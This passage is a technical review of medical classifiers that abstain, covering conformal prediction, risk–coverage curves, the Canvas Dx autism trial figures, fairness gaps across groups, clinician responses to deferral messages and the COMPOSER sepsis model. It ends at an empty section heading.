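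Thresholds by age group work the same way. With a threshold of 0.45 for younger people and 0.75 for older people, the software includes a label only if its probability is at least 55% for a younger person or 25% for an older one. At a predicted risk of 30%, a younger person gets only "not ill", while an older person gets both labels. Both groups now have a 90% inclusion rate, but the software abstains more often on older people because the model is worse at predicting their outcomes.

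Each group needs at least 9 held-out cases of its own for a 90% target. With fewer, the position (n + 1) × 0.9 exceeds n, the number of cases, and the method has to include that label for everybody. The minimum rises to 19 cases for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target.

Li and colleagues show what happens near that minimum. They took a model that predicts death within two years from the clinical records of people with lung cancer, and applied it to 123 patients from another dataset, 28 of whom died. The software released a patient without review if "survives" was the only label in the prediction set, and sent everyone else to a human. The table gives averages over 200 splits of the patients into three groups, one for recalibrating the risks to the new death rate, one for setting the conformal thresholds and one for testing.

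| Rule | Patients sent for review | Share of those who died whom the software released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original risks | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, recalibrated risks | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| A threshold for each class | 95.6% | 1.7% |

Recalibration more than halved the amount of reviewing, and the overall inclusion rate stayed at about 91%, but the software released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The first two figures alone would have hidden this failure. Class thresholds prevented it, but mainly by sending nearly everyone for review.

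Li and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of deaths. In 77% of splits with this allocation, the group used to set thresholds contained 8 or fewer deaths, so the software could not release anyone. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because enlarging that group from 31 to 61 patients almost eliminated the problem, yet the software still sent 85% of patients for review. The model is probably also too weak. With recalibrated risks and one threshold, about 15% of the patients it released died, not far below the 22.8% who died among all patients.

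### What the guarantee does not cover

A conformal guarantee is an average over people. In *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability*, Ernsting, Winter and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. They write that the guarantees "hold for every participant", but their formula doesn't support this. Intervals with a 90% guarantee should miss the true age of about one participant in ten, and the method doesn't identify which ones. Like average accuracy, the 90% figure may not apply to people with unusual brains.

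The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. The inclusion rate a hospital gets has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points around 90% with the 19 patients in the example, and about 1 point with 1,000 patients. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stricter in this respect, because it fails for only a small, preset share of held-out samples.

More seriously for abstention, the guarantee does not apply to the patients who get a single label. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get both labels and 40 get one. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so if 10 sets omit the correct label, as a 90% guarantee allows, all 10 are among the 40 single labels, and 25% of those are wrong.

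In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether intensive-care patients with kidney failure would die in hospital, based on the first day's notes. The conformal sets included the true outcome for 90.4% of patients, just above the target. But 67.1% of patients got both labels, a set that can't be wrong, so all the errors fell on the other 32.9%. About 29% of those patients' single labels were wrong. The sets included the true outcome for 99.7% of patients who died but 81.1% of those who survived, and nearly every survivor with a single label had the label "death".

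The researchers had also balanced their data so that half the patients in it had died, but the true figure was 19%. If the rates for each class stayed the same, the overall inclusion rate in the hospital's real mix of patients would be about 85%, and a single label of "death" would be right only about 37% of the time.

*Act or Defer*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, describes StratCP, a method whose error guarantee covers the patients a doctor would act on. StratCP selects confident predictions so that the expected share of wrong ones stays within a limit, such as 5%. For each remaining patient, it gives a set of possible labels, using only held-out cases that it would also have deferred, since these are harder than average. In a test that predicted a mutation in brain tumours from tissue images, standard conformal prediction was wrong for 9.6% of the patients it selected, and StratCP for 4.6%.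 In another test, with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit. The standard method was wrong for 4.0% of selected patients and StratCP for 4.8%, but StratCP selected 22% more patients.

These guarantees all assume that new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones, so none of them holds if the patients or equipment change. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* set thresholds for each class on one collection of images and tested them on another. The inclusion rate fell from 90.4% to 84.2%. The model accepted fewer cases, 11.5% instead of 32.4%, but the error rate among accepted cases still rose from about 2% to 7%.

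When a model abstains more often than usual, the hospital can tell that something has changed. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports a case with hardly any such warning. Four conformal methods were set to include the correct subtype for 95% of patients. In a new group of patients they did so for only 78% to 85%, even though some of them included a correction for such changes. The method that came closest to 95% gave every patient a single label, so it never abstained and was wrong for about 15% of them.

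### Cost-aware triage in 2026

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency. Under-triage, which gives an urgent patient too low a priority, may delay treatment, whereas over-triage mostly wastes staff time. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to assign one of five levels of urgency, with a penalty for each level of error and a larger penalty for under-triage.

Their confidence score combines the gap between the two most likely levels with signs of poor information, such as missing vital signs, a short or vague description of the complaint, and disagreement between a prediction from the measurements and one from the text. The developer sets the threshold to reach a target coverage. The researchers compared the score with other ways of choosing which cases to defer, using the same predictions for all of them. The table gives results from a dataset of 418,100 emergency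 visits, a fifth of which they kept for testing.

| Rule for deferring | Average penalty at 80% coverage |
|---|---|
| Lowest class probability | 0.315 |
| Highest expected penalty | 0.239 |
| CRS-Triage score | 0.208 |

Most of the improvement comes from accounting for the penalties of different errors. A rule that defers the cases with the highest expected penalty, calculated from the model's own probabilities, achieves about 70% of the gain. The extra signals help less, with under-triage among accepted cases falling only from 5.1% to 4.7%. The study treats the recorded urgency level as correct, although triage staff sometimes misjudge it.

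Penalising under-triage more heavily during training reduces it but increases over-triage. With every patient labelled and equal penalties, 13.0% of patients were under-triaged and 12.6% over-triaged. When the penalty for under-triage was three times as heavy, the figures were 9.6% and 15.1%, and when it was five times as heavy, they were 8.0% and 18.5%. Qiang and colleagues prefer the ratio of three as a practical compromise. But if one under-triage is as bad as three over-triages, regardless of how many levels each error spans, training with a ratio of five gives a slightly lower weighted total (42.5 against 43.9 per 100 patients). The best training penalty may therefore differ from the relative harm of the errors, so a hospital should test several.

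A badly chosen penalty can remove the reason to abstain. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026) presents a system that reads hospital notes and identifies patients whose doctors suspected HIV. It labels a patient only if a conformal set, with a separate threshold for each class, contains exactly one label and the notes resemble earlier cases with that label. One version labelled 68% of 1,373 test patients and deferred 33% of those with suspected HIV. A simpler language model under the same safeguards labelled 48% of the patients and deferred 51% of those with suspected HIV.

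To score such systems, the researchers set a penalty of 1 for missing a suspected case and 0.5 for a false alarm. The penalty for deferring is 0.5 for a suspected case and 0.25 for any other case. Each deferral penalty is half the penalty for the corresponding error, so deferring carries the same average penalty as tossing a coin to choose the label. Choosing the label with the lower expected penalty is never worse than tossing a coin, so a model with calibrated risks could never reduce its total penalty by abstaining.

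Morales-Sánchez and colleagues converted the penalties into a kappa score, which adjusts for chance agreement, and also tested other penalties. A hospital that used their main penalties to set thresholds by the cost rule would get a single cut-off at a risk of one third, with no range for abstention. Halving both deferral penalties would create a range from 14% to 60%. Even under the main penalties, abstention can help if the predicted risks are wrong, as they may be for unusual notes.

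## Judging a classifier that sometimes abstains

A classifier with a reasonable confidence score can look very accurate if it abstains often enough. If it labels only the easiest tenth of patients, its developer might report 99% accuracy, but a hospital couldn't fairly compare that with another product's 90% accuracy on all patients. Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of patients the classifier labels.

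### Comparison with random abstention

Labelling fewer people nearly always means fewer errors, so a drop in the number of errors proves little. A better test is whether the classifier beats random abstention, which on average leaves the error rate unchanged. If a classifier makes E errors when it labels all n people, and then abstains on some and labels only m, random abstention would leave

expected errors = E × m / n

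For example, when the SenseToKnow app labelled only 311 of the 377 toddlers and abstained on the rest, its errors fell from 69 to 37. Abstaining on the same number at random would have left about 57 errors, usually between 51 and 63, so the app's abstentions removed many more errors than chance would explain.

This check needs E, which developers of software that abstains don't always publish. They can usually calculate it just by applying a single cut-off to the scores the software computes for every case.

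### The risk–coverage curve

Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and the risk–coverage curve shows these pairs for every possible threshold. To draw it, the developer sorts the held-out predictions from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the first prediction, the first two, and so on. This invented example has ten predictions, of which the seventh and tenth are wrong.

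| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| First 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| First 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| First 9 | 90% | 1 | 11.1% |
| All 10 | 100% | 2 | 20.0% |

The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage:

area = (1/n) × sum over k from 1 to n of (errors among the k most confident predictions) / k

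The area here is 0.058. Random abstention would on average give a flat line at 20%, with an area of 0.20. A perfect ranking would put both errors last, for an area of 0.031. The score therefore achieves (0.20 − 0.058)/(0.20 − 0.031), or 84%, of the possible improvement over random abstention.

That rescaled figure is more informative than the raw area, which mixes accuracy with how well the confidence score ranks errors. A classifier that is wrong for 5% of people and abstains at random has an area of 0.05. This is better (lower) than 0.058, even though its confidence score doesn't help identify its errors.

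The area under the curve also gives 10% coverage the same weight as 90%. A clinic whose specialists can see a fifth of its patients mainly needs the part of the curve near 80% coverage. If the illness is rare, the clinic also needs the share of ill people correctly labelled at that coverage.

### The Canvas Dx trial

Canvas Dx is prescription software from Cognoa that helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 6 years with suspected developmental delay. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two home videos, trained analysts score the videos, and a doctor answers a second questionnaire. The software converts the answers into a score from 1 to 6 and uses two thresholds to classify it as "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

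*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared the device's output with specialists' diagnoses for 425 children. One specialist examined each child, and another reviewed the child's history and a video of the examination. The two disagreed about 21% of the children, and a third specialist settled those cases.

| Output | Autistic | Other condition, not autistic | Neurotypical | Total |
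|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

All the published accuracy figures come from these counts, but they answer different questions.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many children get a positive or negative result? | 135 / 425 | 31.8% |
| How often is such a result wrong? | 16 / 135 | 11.9% |
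| How often is a positive result right? | 63 / 78 | 80.8% |
| How often is a negative result right? | 56 / 57 | 98.2% |
| Of autistic children who get a result, how many test positive? | 63 / 64 | 98.4% |
| Of all autistic children, how many test positive? | 63 / 122 | 51.6% |
| Of non-autistic children who get a result, how many test negative? | 56 / 71 | 78.9% |
| Of all non-autistic children, how many test negative? | 56 / 303 | 18.5% |

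A health service that wants to know how many autistic children the device will identify needs the 51.6% figure. The 98.4% applies only to children who get a result, and nobody knows beforehand which children will. But the 51.6% on its own makes the device look as if it misses half of all autistic children, when it wrongly cleared only one. Reporting all three outcomes for the autistic children is clearer: 51.6% tested positive, 0.8% tested negative and 47.5% got no result.

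### Two misreadings of the abstentions

Megerian and colleagues mistakenly write that sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5% if the device could not abstain. The device would then have to label the 290 children on whom it abstained, and it would get some of them right. Even tossing a coin for each would give a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%. The real figures would probably be higher, but the trial report doesn't give results for a single cut-off, so readers can't use it to compare the device's abstentions with random ones.

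*App Characteristics and Accuracy Metrics of Available Digital Biomarkers for Autism* (Ponzo, May and colleagues, 2023) makes the same mistake. It puts the 51.6% and 18.5% into the standard formulas and gets an accuracy of 28% and a positive predictive value of 20.3% for Canvas Dx. The formulas assume that every child tests either positive or negative, so they count the 232 non-autistic children without a result as false positives, which gives 63/(63 + 15 + 232), or 20.3%. In fact, 63 of the 78 positive results were right, and the abstentions don't affect that figure.

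The trial's official targets did not include coverage, so a device could meet them while abstaining on 95% of children. According to the decision summary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, the device needed a positive predictive value above 65% and a negative predictive value above 85%. Cognoa had to measure how often the device gave no result, but there was no upper limit on that rate. The FDA's rules for later devices of this type require sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, but don't mention coverage either.

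### Children who got no result

Specialists found at least one developmental or behavioural condition in 91% of the children without a result and 90% of those with one. The 91% figure is therefore not evidence that the device abstains on complicated cases.

Abstention varied more with the type of condition. The device gave no result for 48% of autistic children, 65% of neurotypical children and 78% of those with some other condition. It abstained on 79 of the 106 children with ADHD and on all 8 with a mood disorder. It also abstained less often for children under 3 (61%) than for older children (74%).

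Among autistic children, the device mostly identified those with the greatest needs. It gave a result for 44 of the 65 who needed "very substantial support", 19 of the 51 in the middle category and 1 of the 5 in the mildest. The paper prints identical counts for social communication and for repetitive behaviour, so one set may be a copying error. Doctors probably also find the children with the greatest needs easiest to diagnose, which would make the device less useful than its coverage of autistic children suggests.

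An indeterminate result is still informative. In the trial, 29% of all the children were autistic, but only 20% of those with an indeterminate result were. A doctor who reads "indeterminate" as a 50% chance of autism would greatly overestimate the probability.

The 31.8% coverage figure also excludes some families. Of the 711 children enrolled, 126 never completed the questionnaires and videos, so they got no result either. Another 160 completed them but didn't finish the specialist assessment. Measuring coverage doesn't require a diagnosis, so the researchers could have included those 160.

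### The first 254 prescriptions

Results from the first 254 completed prescriptions look much better.

| | Trial | First 254 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Autism prevalence | 28.7% | 54.7% |
| Children given a result | 135 of 425 (31.8%) | 160 of 254 (63.0%) |
| Wrong results | 16 of 135 (11.9%) | 10 of 160 (6.3%) |
| Positive results that were right | 63 of 78 (80.8%) | 110 of 119 (92.4%) |
| Negative results that were right | 56 of 57 (98.2%) | 40 of 41 (97.6%) |
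| Autistic children who tested positive | 63 of 122 (51.6%) | 110 of 139 (79.1%) |
| Non-autistic children who tested negative | 56 of 303 (18.5%) | 40 of 115 (34.8%) |

The higher prevalence explains the rise in positive predictive value almost completely. To see this, divide the share of autistic children who tested positive by the share of non-autistic children who did:

trial: (63/122) / (15/303) = 10.4

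prescriptions: (110/139) / (9/115) = 10.1

A positive result therefore multiplied the odds of autism by about 10 in both groups. If the trial's figure of 10.4 had held exactly, a prevalence of 54.7% would have given a positive predictive value of 92.7%, and the observed value was 92.4%. Positive results became more reliable because more of the children were autistic, not because the device had become better at telling autistic children from others.

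Referral patterns are the most likely reason for the higher prevalence. The trial recruited children if there was any concern about developmental delay, whereas doctors in ordinary practice may prescribe an autism test mainly when they already suspect autism.

### Why coverage doubled

Prevalence accounts for only part of the rise in coverage. The device gives results to autistic children more often than to others, so coverage should be higher in a sample with more autistic children. If the device had given results at the same rates as in the trial (52.5% for autistic children and 23.4% for the rest), coverage would have risen from 31.8% to 39.3%. It reached 63.0% because those rates also rose, to 79.9% and 42.6%.

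Doctors may have prescribed the test for children with more obvious autism. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, a study of 80 children by Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, gives this some support. Seven primary-care doctors with special training in autism used Canvas Dx between April 2022 and November 2023, and diagnosed autism in 48 of the children (60%). The device gave a result for 40 of those 48, a higher share than in the trial, but for only 2 of the other 32. Referral patterns could therefore explain the increase among autistic children, but this study does not explain the increase among the rest.

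Looser thresholds would raise coverage in both groups. Sohl and colleagues report that Cognoa changed the thresholds after their study ended, to reduce indeterminate results. However, Cognoa's March 2025 summary, published by the FDA (2025), describes the device as identical to the one authorised in 2021 and treats threshold changes as a future plan. Both statements are true if the change came after the summary, in which case the first 254 children may all have been tested with the original thresholds. The published evidence doesn't settle this, but Cognoa could do so by applying the trial's thresholds to the 254 scores and reporting the coverage.

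(The same summary gives the trial's coverage as 31.76% with a confidence interval of 63.58% to 87.67%, which doesn't contain it. The correct interval is about 27% to 36%.)

The reference diagnosis may have affected the accuracy figures, but it can't explain the rise in coverage, because the device produces its output without using that diagnosis. Specialists in the trial examined the children in person, while those assessing the prescription cases reviewed only the questionnaires and videos that the device had used. If a video didn't show a child's repetitive behaviour, the device and the specialists would both lack that information and could reach the same wrong answer.

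This problem is more serious in the study by Sohl and colleagues. All 42 positive and negative results matched the doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors saw the device's output before making those diagnoses, so the agreement does not test the device's accuracy.

### Stricter and looser thresholds

The researchers who analysed the prescriptions also tried other thresholds on the same children, which gives three points on a risk–coverage curve.

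| Thresholds | Children given a result | Wrong results | Autistic children who tested positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 55 (22%) | 0 | 40 of 139 (29%) |
| As used | 160 (63%) | 10 (6.3%) | 110 of 139 (79%) |
| Looser | 205 (81%) | 26 (12.7%) | 120 of 139 (86%) |

Replacing the thresholds in use with the looser ones adds 45 results, 29 right and 16 wrong. The error rate among these extra children is 36%, compared with 12.7% overall. This difference shows that the device was abstaining on hard cases, because if it had abstained at random, these children would have had the same error rate as everyone else.

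The strict thresholds scored 100% on all four accuracy measures, which contradicts the researchers' description of the thresholds in use as the point where all the measures are highest. False positives rose from 9 to 22 with the looser thresholds, yet the researchers call these statistically equivalent on specificity. With so few non-autistic children, a harmful change can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

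### Who funded and wrote the studies

Cognoa has a financial interest in all three sets of results. It submitted the trial to the FDA and appears among the trial authors' affiliations. The trial's last author, Sharief Taraman, was Cognoa's chief executive by 2025. Cognoa also sponsored the study of 80 children, and several of that study's authors were employees with stock options, although an independent third party analysed the data. Two employees and a co-founder with stock in the company were among the four people who wrote the prescription analysis.

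None of this makes the counts wrong, and because they are published, anyone can recalculate the figures. But the children's data are not public, so outsiders can't test other thresholds or compare them with those used in the trial. An independent study in which specialists examine every child, including those without a result, would be more useful than another company analysis.

### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

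Abstention can improve a classifier's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some groups. Jones and colleagues explain this with margins in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). A margin is the model's confidence in its label, made positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the predictions with margins near zero. Whether accuracy then rises depends on whether the remaining confident predictions are mostly right.

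Suppose three groups are the same size, and the margins in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average margins are 1, 0.2 and −0.25. The software abstains whenever the margin is between −1 and 1.

| Group | Accuracy with everyone labelled | Coverage after abstention | Accuracy after abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 58% | 33% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 33% | 32% |
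| All | 61% | 39% | 69% |

The abstention rule raises overall accuracy by 8 points, but it also widens the gap between groups A and B from 26 points to 31 and lowers accuracy in group C. In group C, high-confidence labels are wrong more often than low-confidence ones, so abstaining removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

Groups like C can arise when a model relies on a clue that usually goes with the outcome but doesn't cause it. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to detect the drain. It would then confidently label an untreated patient with a collapsed lung "healthy". The brain-scan models that misclassified people who didn't fit the sample's stereotype may have had a similar problem.

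### Remedies

A stricter threshold for the disadvantaged group may help very little. In the example, even a threshold that left only 0.3% of group B with a label would raise that group's accuracy to just 79%. Calibrating the scores separately for each group would at least show how unreliable the labels are.

Jones and colleagues found that selective prediction can work well if the model is equally accurate for every group before it abstains. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, describes how they trained such models with group distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases, so a small group has little influence. This method minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst:

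choose the model with the smallest value of max over groups g of (average training loss in group g)

The method requires the developer to know which group each training case belongs to, and to have chosen the right groups. Jones and colleagues call for ways to train such models with less of this information. They also leave open how to account for the drawbacks of abstaining and for differences in coverage. Coverage matters because equal accuracy among the people who get labels is of little benefit to a group whose members rarely get one.

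### Coverage and error by group

The Canvas Dx trial shows why studies need to report both coverage (the share of children who get a result) and the accuracy of those results. Coverage was similar for girls (29%) and boys (33%), but 9 of the girls' 45 results were wrong (20%), compared with 7 of the boys' 90 (8%). Positive results were correct for 12 of 20 girls and 51 of 58 boys.

Megerian and colleagues report no difference by sex because the confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.017 for the difference in how often positive results were correct. This is not conclusive, since the trial compared many groups. Much of the gap probably comes from prevalence, because a smaller share of the girls with results were autistic. Among non-autistic children with a result, the device wrongly flagged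 8 of 32 girls and 7 of 39 boys, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, only 60% of girls' positive results were correct, and their parents need to know that.

The trial found no sign of the high false-alarm rate that SenseToKnow had for Black toddlers. Canvas Dx gave results for 27 of 77 Black children and was wrong about one, though 27 is a small sample.

The table below has space for the figures a developer should report for each group. The first two rows come from the 254 prescriptions. The others are blank because routine use of the device doesn't record race or income.

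| Group | Children | Given a result | Wrong results | Autistic children who tested positive | Non-autistic children who tested negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74 | 48 (65%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Boys | 180 | 112 (62%) | 5 of 112 (4%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 27 of 80 (34%) |
| Each ethnic group | | | | | |
| Each income group | | | | | |

The last two columns include children without a result in the denominator, so the device can't appear to perform well on a group just because it abstains on most of its members. The counts matter as much as the percentages, because a perfect record on a few children is weak evidence.

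## What happens when clinicians use a model that abstains

Researchers often use old records to estimate how well a doctor and a model would work together. They take the model's label for cases where its confidence is high, and use decisions that doctors made earlier, without the model, for the rest. Researchers tested CoDoC this way. The method assumes that a doctor who reads "the model defers to you" makes the same decision as they would without the model.

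Developers make the same assumption when they propose hiding doubtful advice. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), for example, suggests that a medical model should show a recommendation only when its confidence passes a threshold, because clinicians have to check every suggestion they see.

### A randomised test with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on the treatment of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for which the standard treatments are antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively. A patient can have any combination of these causes or none. The researchers wrote up the cases of 45 real patients, and at least four physicians reviewed each patient's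 record to determine the true diagnoses.

The 259 clinicians worked in nine US states, and each assessed nine of the patients online. They assessed the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a score from 0 to 100 for every cause. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of them. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral meant the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

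The table covers only the predictions that the second group could not see, nearly all of which were wrong. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
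| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Conditions missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians who read "the model defers to you" missed needed treatments about as often as clinicians who saw the wrong predictions, and about a third more often than with no AI. Many seem to have read the deferral as a "no". Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

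The evidence against the assumption is weaker for diagnosis, the main outcome the researchers had registered in advance. Diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its starting level, and the rise in missed conditions, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. Wrong diagnoses fell by the same 7 percentage points, so the change looks more like reluctance to say "yes" than a loss of skill.

The researchers compared each AI group only with the no-AI cases, so they did not test whether hiding the predictions was better than showing them (55% accuracy against 50%). The estimates also come from separate statistical models and are slightly inconsistent. If clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments and gave 41% of unneeded ones, they must have been right at least 58% of the time, which is higher than the 55% estimate.

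Everyone saw the no-AI cases first, and no group continued without AI, so tiredness could also account for some of the missed treatments. In the deferral group, clinicians' accuracy on cases where the prediction stayed visible rose from 76% to 83%. This is some evidence against tiredness, but the predictions they saw were mostly correct, which could have hidden its effect.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and may seem to explain the whole illness. Experience may also matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. Among the 78 who had used one, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced clinicians were older and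 more often physicians. Profession probably doesn't explain the difference, though, because missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

### What a hand-picked mechanism can show

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Of the 135 predictions (three for each patient), they hid 28, of which about 25 were wrong. The other 107 were 91% accurate, so about 10 wrong predictions stayed on the screen. The paper's main text, however, describes the mechanism as withholding every incorrect prediction.

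Choosing by hand let the researchers study the clinicians' reaction separately from the quality of the confidence score. With a real score, they could not have told whether the score or the message caused any poor performance by the clinicians.

However, the study can't show how much a hospital would gain, because an ordinary confidence score doesn't find predictions that are wrong 89% of the time. If a calibrated model chooses the more probable of two labels, even its least confident labels are right at least half the time. For instance, 34 of the 66 labels that the SenseToKnow autism app withheld would have been right. A real abstention mechanism would therefore also hide many correct predictions, and clinicians would lose the benefit of seeing them.

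On average, weighted by the number of predictions in each group, clinicians made the right treatment decision about 73% of the time alone, 75% when they saw every prediction and 77% when the hand-picked predictions were hidden. The last figure is probably close to the highest accuracy they could reach with this model.

### How the message changes decisions

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) varied what people were told when a model deferred to them. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images on which the model had deferred, 20 with each of four kinds of message. The researchers chose the images so that the model's hidden prediction was right for half of them. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the published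 averages.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral helped, perhaps because they guessed that the image was difficult and looked more carefully. Showing them the prediction did harm. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had got wrong. Without seeing the prediction, people already agreed with the model on 70% of the images it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so its answer had more room to mislead them than to help them.

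If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help if the model was right on more than 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7), or 63%, of the images it deferred. It was right on 58% of the full set of deferred images, so the harm there would have been under 1 point. A hospital can run the same check by recording the model's withheld prediction for each case the model defers.

A deferral message helped the photograph viewers and seems to have harmed the clinicians. One difference is that a deferral covered the whole photograph, while the clinicians still saw scores for the patient's other possible conditions. The comparison groups also differed, because even the photograph viewers who saw no message knew they were working with an AI. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data or for experts. Hospitals therefore need to test the wording of their own deferral messages.

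Neither study tested a message telling clinicians how often the condition is present when the model defers. That figure can be far from 50%, and in the Canvas Dx trial it was 20%.

### Showing a confidence score instead

A less drastic design shows every prediction with its confidence score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises several experiments on how people respond to stated confidence. In one, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so a warning to rely on their own judgement didn't help. In another, by Rechkemmer and Yin, stated confidence influenced what people believed, but the accuracy they had seen for themselves had more effect on whether they accepted the advice. Hedged wording made people accept less advice overall without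 making them more accurate.

There is less evidence from clinicians. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, the experts still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. This doesn't show whether the scores helped, because the study had no comparison group without scores and some of the wrong predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores.

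*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared clinicians diagnosing autism with and without AI support. The clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. They felt somewhat more confident with AI support (the paper calls this difference significant, although p = 0.058), but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. The developers now plan to display the model's certainty next to its label. They will have to keep it simple, because *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, warns that clinicians may ignore complicated uncertainty information and treat the output as either right or wrong.

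### How COMPOSER detects unfamiliar patients

The best-documented hospital model that abstains is COMPOSER, which the University of California San Diego developed to predict sepsis. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know*, describe how it works. Every hour, a neural network compresses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. COMPOSER then compares the list with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set it computes

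p = (reference examples at least as unusual as the new patient) / (all reference examples in the set)

An example is unusual if it is not very similar to the others. If p is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate". Otherwise, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis.

Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples, and 30 of the sepsis examples and 20 of the non-sepsis examples are at least as unusual as the new patient. The two values of p are 0.03 and 0.02, so COMPOSER abstains. If either count had been 200, it would have calculated a risk.

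COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to check whether a patient is familiar, not to build a set of possible labels. It therefore abstains when a patient is unfamiliar, which is a form of novelty rejection, but still gives a score to a familiar patient whose risk is close to 50%.

COMPOSER rejected between 14% and 25% of patient-hours, depending on the hospital and department, which is more than the 5% of ordinary cases that its threshold of 0.05 might suggest. This is probably because the developers selected the reference examples using limits on missing data and prediction error rather than at random, so an ordinary patient with several missing tests can look unusual by comparison. In emergency departments, COMPOSER abstained on 7% to 10% of the hours leading up to sepsis and 14% to 16% of the others.

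The developers report that COMPOSER raised 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than baseline models. Part of that reduction may come from other differences between the models, since they did not compare COMPOSER with a version that lacked only the abstention step. Some of the figures also conflict. In one hospital's intensive care units, a simpler neural network raised nearly seven times as many false alarms as COMPOSER, yet the two had almost the same positive predictive value (23.0% and 24.3%). For that to be true, the simpler network would have to raise over six times as many correct alarms, which is impossible because COMPOSER had already caught 79% of the hours it was meant to catch.

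Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that a patient with few results might get more laboratory tests.

### The before-and-after hospital study

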